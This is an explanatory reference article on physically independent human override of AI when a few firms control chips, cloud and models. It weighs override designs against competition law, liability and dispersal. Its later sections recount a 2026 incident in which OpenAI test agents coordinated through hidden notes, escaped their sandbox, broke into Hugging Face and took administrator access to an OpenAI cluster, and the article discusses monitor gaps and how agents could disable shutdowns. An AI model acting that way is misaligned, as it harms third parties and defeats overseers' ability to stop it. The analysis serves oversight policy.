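# Independent Human Override of AI When a Few Firms Own the Infrastructure

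## What a physically independent override is

An independent override is a way for someone outside the firm running an artificial intelligence (AI) system to slow or stop that system through a physical path that neither the firm nor the system controls. A breaker on the power line into a data centre would qualify if a public authority controlled it and nobody inside the building could bypass it. The popular term "kill switch" is broader and covers any emergency stop, including those that AI developers write into their own software and operate themselves.

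US lawmakers began seriously considering the idea in 2026, after incidents including a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a kill-switch requirement nearly two years earlier, told an expert panel to study the option, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

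The military faced the underlying problem first. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that, in the debate over autonomous weapons, "human-on-the-loop" means that a person need not approve each action but can override the machine, with a "finger on the button" for emergencies. An independent override also requires that this person be outside the organisation running the machine.

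### What there is to stop

The AI stack consists of the layers AI depends on: chip design and manufacture, data centres and their power supply, cloud services, models, and applications. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) maps what happens when each layer fails. Failures in the physical inputs or the data centres spread to the models and then to the applications. The map is meant for governments worried about losing access to AI, but it also shows where an outsider could intervene. Intervening at some layers would take effect too slowly to be useful. A shortage of critical minerals delays the next generation of chips but doesn't affect chips already running, whereas a loss of electricity directly affects the computing.

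The chips in question are accelerators, specialised processors such as GPUs that train and run large AI models. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Serving means running the finished model for its users, and it takes far less hardware. An override that ends a training run still leaves every finished copy of earlier weights intact, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can serve it.

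A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "AI system" for a model together with the components around it, such as an interface or a content filter. Its glossary defines an AI agent as one that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent may create files, act on the web or hand work to other agents. Halting it doesn't undo what it has already done, so the document also calls for ways to reverse an agent's actions.

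### The range of stops

The most readily available way to stop an AI system is through its developer, which can end a process, suspend an account or withdraw a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Salesforce's MuleSoft sells businesses a related product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to act.

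The data-centre operator, one step further out, can switch off servers or whole halls. It may be the developer itself or a cloud company that sells computing to the developer.

A stop can also be built into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed accelerators that would run only with a valid operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires.

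Cutting a data centre's network cables leaves its machines running but unable to communicate with the outside. Cutting its grid supply stops the computing, but only once the backup power runs out.

An override can be graduated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* advises agent developers to provide a range of responses, from slowing or pausing the system to isolating it or terminating it fully. It cites IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often an agent may use its tools and reserves an unrecoverable kill switch for critical cases. Someone whose only option is the kill switch will hesitate to use it when the evidence is ambiguous.

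### Why there is no single plug

A factory kill switch is simple because it stops one machine in one place. Axios notes that a company can turn off individual AI servers, but a strong AI system runs across many of them. According to the Indian Express, those servers are in data centres around the world, with backup systems that save workloads in an outage.

Three things make it hard to stop a large model by cutting power. One running copy may occupy many accelerators at once. The developer runs many such copies at different sites, and engineers designed the service to move traffic to another site when one fails, as it would if an override cut its power. A power cut also does not erase the model's weights, which are kept in storage.

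Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point goes further. She told ITPro that AI is on phones, on laptops and across networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". That is right about AI in general but less so about the systems that worry people most, because the largest models need racks of accelerators and can't run on a phone. Those models still have no single plug, so an override needs a list of every place to cut the power, and it will miss any place not on the list. Nobody can complete that list for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

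### Independent of what?

Existing rules already provide for some independence. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button. A Chinese framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control". Singapore's media regulator recommends putting kill switches on a control plane (a separate layer of software that manages the agent) that the agent cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* derives a baseline from these rules: human control should be "architecturally independent of the agent it governs".

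Such an override is independent of the agent, but the developer may still hold the switch, and an employee, or an intruder with the employee's credentials, could disable it. The document's guidance on agents covers those that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and expressly excludes those that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as engineered. An outside override would have to handle those agents too, which requires three further kinds of independence.

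An override is physically independent if it works through a path that neither the firm nor the AI system can alter. If someone with every password in the company could disable the override from a keyboard, it is not physically independent.

Institutional independence means that the holder does not rely on the firm for money, staff or permission. It can exist without physical independence. Under the kill-switch bill in Congress, as The Indian Express describes it, the Department of Homeland Security would gain authority to shut systems off, but the AI companies would have set up the mechanism. Physical independence can also exist without institutional independence. An electricity company has its own breakers, but may be very reluctant to open the one that serves its largest customer.

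Informational independence means that the holder of the override can learn of danger without relying on the firm to report it. The monitoring that Axios describes at OpenAI and Anthropic runs inside those companies. If an agency has a perfect breaker but gets warnings only from the developer, it will in practice pull the breaker only when the developer asks.

### The word "sovereign"

No law, standard or authoritative text has fixed the meaning of "sovereign human override", and the word "sovereign" can be read in two different ways.

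In policy writing, "sovereign" usually refers to a state. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies for strengthening a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure, and conclude that almost no country could control the full stack. Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute observes that companies and citizen groups also claim digital sovereignty, and argues that the term should mean legitimate control, not just power over a technology. Khodjaev's *The Sovereignty Question* uses "sovereign override" for a state that sets aside the rules of AI governance because it wants the technology for itself, which is close to the opposite of a safety device.

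The other sense is final human authority over machines. The closest source for the whole phrase uses this sense. Okamoto's *Sovereignty by Design* proposes "Feeder Sovereignty", a legally governed authority to prioritise, limit or suspend the electricity that AI computing consumes. He would keep that authority physically and organisationally separate from any software that AI manages, and would anchor its rules in tamper-resistant hardware. His model is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which no software can overrule and which stops the reaction while cooling continues. His power cut would likewise leave cooling and fire suppression running. Okamoto is an executive at the Japanese grid company TEPCO Power Grid, and he wrote the paper as an invited opinion piece for a power engineers' magazine. He gives power engineers the job of safeguarding the arrangement. The proposal is a statement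 of principle and has no tested design behind it.

An override can meet one of these senses without meeting the other. A government could have an excellent switch and use it against its critics. An opinion article published in August 2026 by GARP, a professional body for risk managers, argues that no act becomes legitimate "merely because a human official chose it".

Some writers also call AI systems themselves "sovereign". Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human contrasts "sovereign" AI systems with obedient ones, and Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On the loose*, warns of "self-sovereign" agents that hold on to their own computing power, money and copies of themselves. The term "independent override" avoids this ambiguity.

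### Five tests of a meaningful override

Even an independent switch can be useless when it is needed, and several works list what human control requires. According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), operators need an adequate picture of the situation, controls they can use and the authority to make final decisions. The University of York says people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity.

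Those lists mostly cover the period up to the stop, but an override also has to stay in effect for the following weeks. The five tests below are this reference's own framework, under which an override is meaningful only if its holder passes all of them.

1. The holder can know. Evidence of danger arrives early enough to act on, from a source the firm cannot silence, and the holder can tell it from a false alarm.
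2. The holder can order. Someone has the legal authority to call a stop and can reach a decision in the time available, and that person or body still serves the public.
3. The holder can execute. The order reaches the hardware and the computing slows or ceases, whether or not the firm and the AI system cooperate.
4. The holder can make the stop last. The system does not reappear the next morning at another site, from another copy of the weights.
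5. The holder can afford it. Hospitals, banks and public services that rely on the system have some way to carry on without it.

Failing the last test can undo success on the other four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep its authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. An override holder in that position will delay the order or reverse it within hours. Okamoto's proposal is strong on one test, execution ("Cut the power, and it stops"), but does not explain how anyone would learn that a shutdown was needed.

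Because an override has to pass every test, its weak points multiply. Suppose that each of the five steps works 90% of the time and that the steps fail independently of one another. The chance that all five work is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. An override made entirely of parts that sound reliable would fail about two times in five. To bring the whole up to 90%, each step would have to work about 98% of the time.

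The same calculation shows that a better breaker can't make up for a missing alarm. Suppose an override has five steps. The first, knowing that it is needed, has a 50% chance of success, and the other four have a 99% chance each. The override then works 48% of the time. Making the other four steps perfect raises that to only 50%, while raising the chance of knowing to 90% raises it to 86%.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such probabilities for a real override, and real steps are not independent. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole chain could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. A cleaner method is to estimate how likely each step is to work given that the earlier ones have worked. Multiplying those probabilities gives the chance that the whole chain works, however the steps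 are connected.

Even that assumes steps fail by chance, which is reasonable for equipment faults such as a stuck relay. But a firm that wants to stay online, or an AI agent acting to keep itself running, would target the step that was easiest to defeat, so each step's reliability has to be measured in tests where someone is trying to make it fail.

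## The argument from concentration

One case for an independent override starts from the structure of the AI industry. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability, and the infrastructure it runs on, is gathering in a few firms.
2. Each firm's own means of stopping its systems depends on that firm's interests, staff and software.
3. Markets and courts act too slowly to check the firms in an emergency.
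4. A physical means of stopping the systems, held outside the firms, could act in time.
5. So someone outside the firms should hold such a means.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises as written. It also requires that some AI systems could do grave damage within hours or days, and that an override would prevent more harm than it caused. Someone who doubts either claim can accept all four premises and still oppose an override.

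The first premise also supports the argument less than it seems to. A dangerous system needs stopping whether its developer is one of three firms or one of fifty. Concentration does leave customers and governments with few alternatives to a firm that misbehaves, and it gives an outsider only a few places to install a switch.

### Concentration, layer by layer

The table gives market shares that Jackson and Hogg (2025) compiled for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. The table's last row, on models, comes from the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, which has data to April 2026.

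| Layer | Largest suppliers | Reported global share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | over 80% |
| Advanced AI chip manufacture | TSMC | over 80% |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 60% together |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | over 60% together |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | over 60% together |
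| Language models | 47 developers, 8 of them at the price-quality frontier | no reliable figure |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet kind that the newest chips require. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology.

These shares are rough. Jackson and Hogg did not define the markets as a competition case would require, and other counts differ. The OECD brief, for example, gives the three cloud companies 74% and Nvidia 90% of GPUs, both for 2023. Nvidia's share also covers only GPUs, not the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. In China, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the accelerator market in 2025 and Huawei 28%.

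People who say that "two or three corporations" control AI are right about cloud services, memory and design software. They understate the concentration in lithography, chip manufacture and GPUs, where a single company dominates each market, and they are wrong about models. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best model available at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years. The eight include large technology companies and specialised newcomers, from both the United States and China, and a model typically remains the best at its price for only a few months. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, mentions another of the think tank's reports, which counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems.

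Fewer than eight firms may have the systems an override is meant for. A cheap model can count as being at the frontier because it is the best at its price, even if it is far less capable than the top models.

The developers also share suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier, so infrastructure can be concentrated even when the choice of products is varied. This is useful for an override because a switch at a shared supplier could reach several developers at once.

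But a company with a large market share cannot necessarily halt an AI system. ASML, like a supplier of critical minerals, can affect only future chips. The companies able to halt a system today are the ones operating its hardware, and cloud market shares are a poor way to identify them. Those shares cover all cloud computing, not only AI, and leave out clusters that a firm builds for itself. They also understate newer suppliers. Oracle has signed a $300 billion contract to provide computing to OpenAI, and companies such as CoreWeave rent out only AI computing. There are more than three operators, though probably still few enough for a regulator to know them all.

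About 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. How much of it an override could cover would therefore depend mostly on whether those two countries joined.

### Ownership across the layers

Firms at different layers increasingly own parts of one another. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division its main training partner. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI dates from 2019. For September and October 2025 alone, Jackson and Hogg list a planned Nvidia investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI, an option for OpenAI to acquire 10% of Nvidia's rival AMD, and Nvidia's purchase of about 4% of Intel. ASML took an 11% stake in the French model developer Mistral.

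Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, a leading site for downloading model weights, as The Next Web reported in September 2026 in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. The accelerator and the download site, two places where an outsider might want to intervene, would then belong to one company.

These ties matter because the companies that operate the hardware might have to act against firms they partly own. If a regulator ordered Amazon to cut off Anthropic's servers, Amazon would damage its own investment and lose a large customer by complying. Nvidia has agreed to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, so idle machines there could cost Nvidia money. Neither company would necessarily refuse a lawful order, but a cloud company with a stake in a developer is a weak candidate to hold an independent override.

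### How far the firms can stop themselves

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes frontier developers as centralised in three ways, because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and writes the rules of access. This description fits Google, but it fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well because they rent much of their computing from companies that could turn it off.

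Stanger's better evidence is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created in 2020 to review content decisions and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She concludes that when a firm sets up a body to supervise it, the firm still controls that body's remit and lifespan.

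The precedent has limits, because Facebook faced no emergency in January 2025 and lost little by going around the board. A developer has much stronger reasons to stop a system that is wrecking the developer's own servers. Those reasons weaken when outsiders bear the damage, or when a rival would take its customers during the outage. The developer's employees may notice the problem first, but they take instructions from the firm and can lose their jobs for defying it.

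Developers do sometimes hold back voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. Stanger accepts that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm made the decision alone. An override poses a further difficulty, because switching off a product that paying customers already rely on costs a firm much more than withholding a new one.

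The dependence on software is the easiest part of the premise to document. As CNAS notes, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated testing environment, the company's own safeguard, and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### Markets, courts and regulators

The market for AI models moves fast by ordinary standards, but too slowly to stop a dangerous product the same day. The OECD finds that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers may still take months to leave a dangerous product, and the people it harms may not be customers at all. Jackson and Hogg list obstacles to leaving such as multi-year contracts, fees for moving data out of a cloud, and Nvidia's CUDA software, which ties customers' programs to the company's chips.

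Courts can act faster than the premise assumes. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, sometimes within hours, but only after someone brings a case with evidence. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe a system, make a decision about it and carry it out). A judge has only legal sovereignty, so the order works only if the firm complies.

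Cruzes is an engineer at Ciena, which makes network equipment, and wrote in a personal capacity. He proposes achieving operational sovereignty partly by having AI agents coordinate data centres, networks and power supplies in real time. The agents might run the infrastructure well, but an override that passed through them would not be independent of AI.

The premise leaves out regulators. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator, that would test models before release. Stanger reports both but distrusts the first because its benchmarks are classified and the second because industry would fund it. Both also check models only before release,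 so neither gives anyone a way to halt a model that passes its tests and later turns out to be dangerous.

So the claim about speed holds in a narrower form. Markets, courts and regulators can influence what a firm builds and releases, and a court may be able to order the firm to stop an AI system in time, but none of them can stop it themselves if the firm fails to.

### Why concentration cuts both ways

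The claim that an outside switch could do better rests on an older idea, that hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. The standard statement of this idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, owners can deny people the use of chips, chips can be counted and their performance measured, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Governments could therefore use computing power to see who is developing what, steer resources, and enforce rules, in some cases through mechanisms built into the chips. The paper also warns that such controls could themselves concentrate power.

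A small calculation shows why a few choke points help. Suppose that an override is worth having only if it covers at least 80% of accelerators, because operators could move a dangerous system to whatever hardware is left. Suppose also that each supplier has a 50% chance of agreeing to build it in. If one company supplies 80% of the market, the chance of reaching the target is 50%. If ten companies have 10% each and decide independently, at least eight must agree, and the chance of that is

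(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

Average coverage is no worse with the ten companies than with the single large supplier, but it almost never gets high enough to be useful. The single supplier provides either full coverage or none. These numbers are invented, and a law could bind all ten companies at once, which would remove much of the difference.

The same facts give the large supplier its leverage. Only Nvidia can put a mechanism inside an Nvidia chip. A government that wanted one would depend on Nvidia's engineers to design it and largely on Nvidia's word that it worked. In the example, a dominant supplier's chance of agreeing would have to fall below 5.5% before the fragmented market offered better odds. That threshold is low, but a company worth trillions of dollars has ways to resist that could push its chance of agreeing below it. The OECD warns that dominant firms spanning several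 layers could shape regulation through undue influence. Marciniak observes that the largest data-centre customers can affect how electricity systems are planned while remaining free to choose among jurisdictions. If a state insisted on a breaker under public control, the next data centre might be built elsewhere. Even if the switch is built, a firm with that much influence may try to capture whoever controls it.

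Since 2024, the choke points at ASML and TSMC have held, but the one in chip design has loosened a little as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators and Huawei gains ground in China. A licence built only into Nvidia chips would miss anything that Google runs on its own accelerators. The companies at the tightest choke points can't stop a system today, and the operators that can are more numerous and change more often.

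The effect of a switch at one site depends on what is running there. Cruzes rates large training runs as hard to move, because their accelerators must work in step, and rates serving trained models as moderately easy to move. His ratings are qualitative, but they suggest that the fourth premise is strongest for systems still in training.

### Competition law and liability

Competition law is another possible response to concentration besides an override, and it arguably addresses the cause most directly. Authorities already have legal powers over mergers and exclusive contracts. The OECD says they may have reason to intervene when an agreement keeps rivals from essential inputs such as computing. If authorities succeeded in reducing concentration, no single firm would be too important to discipline, and a government or a hospital could drop a reckless supplier without losing AI altogether.

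Jackson and Hogg describe competition enforcement across OECD countries as limited so far, with some investigations under way, and note that many partnerships fall below the thresholds for merger review. Timing is also hard, because acting early may hamper innovation and waiting may let the leaders become entrenched. For someone who wants an override, a more basic objection is that splitting one developer into three produces three firms that can each run a dangerous system, under more pressure to release it first. The split might also break up the choke points that an override needs. Marciniak, whose concern is human rights rather than runaway systems, also calls competition enforcement necessary but insufficient.

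Liability makes developers pay for the harm their systems do, which gives them a reason to build good ways to stop those systems and to use them early. Insurers would add to this incentive by charging careless firms more. This approach doesn't require officials to understand a system better than its engineers do.

Liability works well for harms a firm can afford to pay for. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the firm can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion, a tenth of the expected damage. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Liability can make a firm more willing to use its own switch, but it deters least in the disasters that an override is meant for, and the compensation arrives too late.

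### Public computing and national programmes

Governments can also build computing capacity themselves. The strongest argument for this is that outsiders can't check claims about frontier systems without substantial hardware. Marciniak asks whether universities and public-interest researchers have enough capacity to test those claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating. Such independent testing would help whoever holds the override power know when an override was needed.

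Stanger would go further and have civil society run AI for local communities, with public libraries as natural hosts. By her own estimates, a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full federal system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The full system's annual cost would be 1.4% to 2.1% of the $700 billion she gives for the industry's infrastructure spending this year. An advocate of an override would reply that running a public data centre next to a private one doesn't stop the private one.

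National "sovereign AI" programmes are the largest effort of this kind. Tanner and colleagues explain that governments started them because they worried about relying on a small number of firms and jurisdictions. According to CNAS (2026), governments also feared that Washington might restrict access. The CNAS index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 by June 2026, spread over 67 countries. Most programmes are small. Forty percent of the countries have a single project, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment.

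Countries with their own AI projects still depend on layers of technology that a few firms control. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects, and roughly half of all projects disclose an American partner. CNAS concludes that a country building its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies only shifts its exposure to another layer of American technology.

Products sold as sovereign have the same weakness. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reviews what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments under that label, and finds that the offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". Nvidia has led or supported ready-made "AI factories" in 25 countries. Buyers keep their data in their own country, but would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to AMD or Intel. OpenAI adapts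 its models to local languages but doesn't let buyers inspect or modify the underlying system. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive such an order.

The review covers flagship products and relies on public information, so it doesn't show how common each kind of dependence is. Its publisher, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. The funding gives little reason to doubt a finding that is unwelcome to all four, but more reason to be cautious about the advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers.

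For an override, dependence on foreign suppliers matters less than this literature suggests. Sovereignty programmes aim to keep AI running when a foreign supplier wants to cut it off, whereas an override is meant to stop it. The "kill switch" that Meinhardt and colleagues describe as a risk to European defence agencies is one in American hands. A government can cut the power to Nvidia chips housed in its own telecoms company's building, even though a foreign company designed them. Some of the arrangements in the Stanford review, such as clouds run by a local operator or disconnected from the supplier's network, would therefore give a state real control over the machines on its soil. For nearly every country, those machines are a small fraction of the world's total, so the state could protect itself from systems in its own data centres but not from one running in Virginia.

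### Dispersing capability

The remaining alternative is to spread AI so widely that nobody dominates it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, a blog essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues that no party, whether a government, a safety-minded laboratory or a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It points out that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to take away freedoms in ways people later regretted. It also expresses doubt that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future, which challenges any plan to rely on today's choke points.

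Stanger concedes that the technology is moving the other way, towards larger systems in larger data centres. Small machines are improving too. She cites a laptop chip from Nvidia and Microsoft that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, which she says approaches frontier capability. That seems generous, given that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 23 times as many. She also notes that an agent on someone's own computer is still under its maker's control if the maker writes its permissions.

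Dispersal conflicts with an override more sharply than the other remedies do. As with any open-weight model, nobody could list every place to cut the power. Supporters of dispersal can answer that many independent systems are less likely to fail together, and that there would be no central switch to steal. Which side is right depends largely on how much damage a single copy could do. Dispersal multiplies the danger if one copy in the wrong hands could help cause a catastrophe. But if the main danger is one firm or government dominating everyone else, an override built on concentrated infrastructure preserves the conditions that make domination possible.

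Stanger's own scheme suggests a partial solution. She would leave most capabilities open to everyone and require people to prove their identity and location before using the most dangerous ones. An override limited to the systems with those dangerous capabilities could coexist with wide access to the rest, as long as the dangerous systems still need large data centres.

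## Noticing the danger and ordering a stop in time

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The break-in left a detailed record, so it is a good test of an override's first two tasks, which are learning that a stop is needed and having the authority to order one in time.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another on an internal server, then went looking for answers on other companies' systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

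### The Hugging Face incident by date

The dates 9, 11 and 13 July in the table come from Hugging Face, as reported by the blogger Dubach. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
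| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server and resumes testing; the agents get back onto the internet |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered from its records |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
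| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads it to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI had the first evidence more than six weeks before the attack but did not recognise what it meant. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board, which another OpenAI team had seen in May. They fixed the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

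OpenAI also had monitors that might have raised the alarm. They read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but OpenAI had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it in hindsight and, during its investigation, tuned its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred.

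### What an outsider could have known

Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had contained the intrusion and told law enforcement by 16 July. A public authority could therefore have known about the attack five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible for the breach, but the model behind it was unknown, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes. An official able to cut power to any large AI data centre in the country would not have known which system to stop, and would have had to shut down all the data centres, guess, or wait.

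Once Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, it had no way of knowing that they were still active. Between then and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters without OpenAI noticing during that time.

The White House was no better placed. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. His information therefore originated with the firm that an override would have had to restrain.

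The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in Congress that its sponsors announced on 9 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such guidelines would help trace agents that companies release openly. They would probably have done little in July, when the agents were using other people's credentials and OpenAI did not know they had got out.

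### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to the most severe alerts. On-call staff must now pause the activity in question unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says it is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

The most useful feature of this rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause, because work must stop unless somebody can prove it is safe. Usually, work continues until somebody proves it is dangerous, and in early July nobody at OpenAI could have proved that.

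Half an hour is short for a person but not for a swarm of agents. Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. Spread evenly over the five days from 9 to 13 July, that is

17,613 / (5 × 24) ≈ 147 actions an hour,

or about 73 in the time the rule allows. The agents took two days to get from their first recovered action to Hugging Face's production systems, so a pause after 30 minutes would have been soon enough, provided that an alert had sounded at the start. A faster attack could be over before the half hour was up.

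OpenAI says it aims to make shutdowns for severe issues fully autonomous. That would remove this delay, but no person would be there to recognise a false alarm. The shutdown program would also have to run somewhere the agents could not reach. On 19 July the agents had administrator access to a cluster that supported the machines they were working on, and could probably have disabled any shutdown program that depended on that cluster.

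OpenAI runs both measures itself. It decides which alerts are severe, its employees answer them, and it can change the rule when it likes. An outside holder could adopt the same default of pausing when an alert is unexplained, but it would need to receive the alerts.

### Evaluators inside the firms

Placing outside evaluators inside a firm is one way to get information about it. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower AI development and committing Anthropic to hosting such evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

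Such an evaluator working at OpenAI in May would have learned nothing from the monitors' alerts, because the monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. An evaluator free to question any team might have heard about the message board. More usefully, they might have asked, before any test began, why the company was running its riskiest tests without its best warning system. Outsiders are probably better at finding such gaps than at spotting an attack as it happens.

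How much outside reviewers find will depend on who sets the terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. They produced 91 pages on that week, but the signs that OpenAI missed in May fall outside it, as do the last six days, when the agents were inside OpenAI's network. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the general point that a reviewer who sees only what the laboratory selects is external but not independent.

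Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark and a remedy from the state's expert panel, under which California would license auditors and officials might assign them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. In Congress, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on overseeing advanced AI, would reportedly guarantee embedded access for verification organisations.

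The September pledges would improve on what existed in July, but the holder of an override would still depend on the companies for information. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Evaluators who find something alarming help the holder only if they may report it directly, without the company's consent. A law could require both continued access and direct reporting.

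Employees are another source of warnings. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects staff who report certain risks, and the panel would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. Such protection would have helped in May only if someone on the team that saw the message board had understood what it meant.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has the most detailed published text of the bills that would let the US government order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

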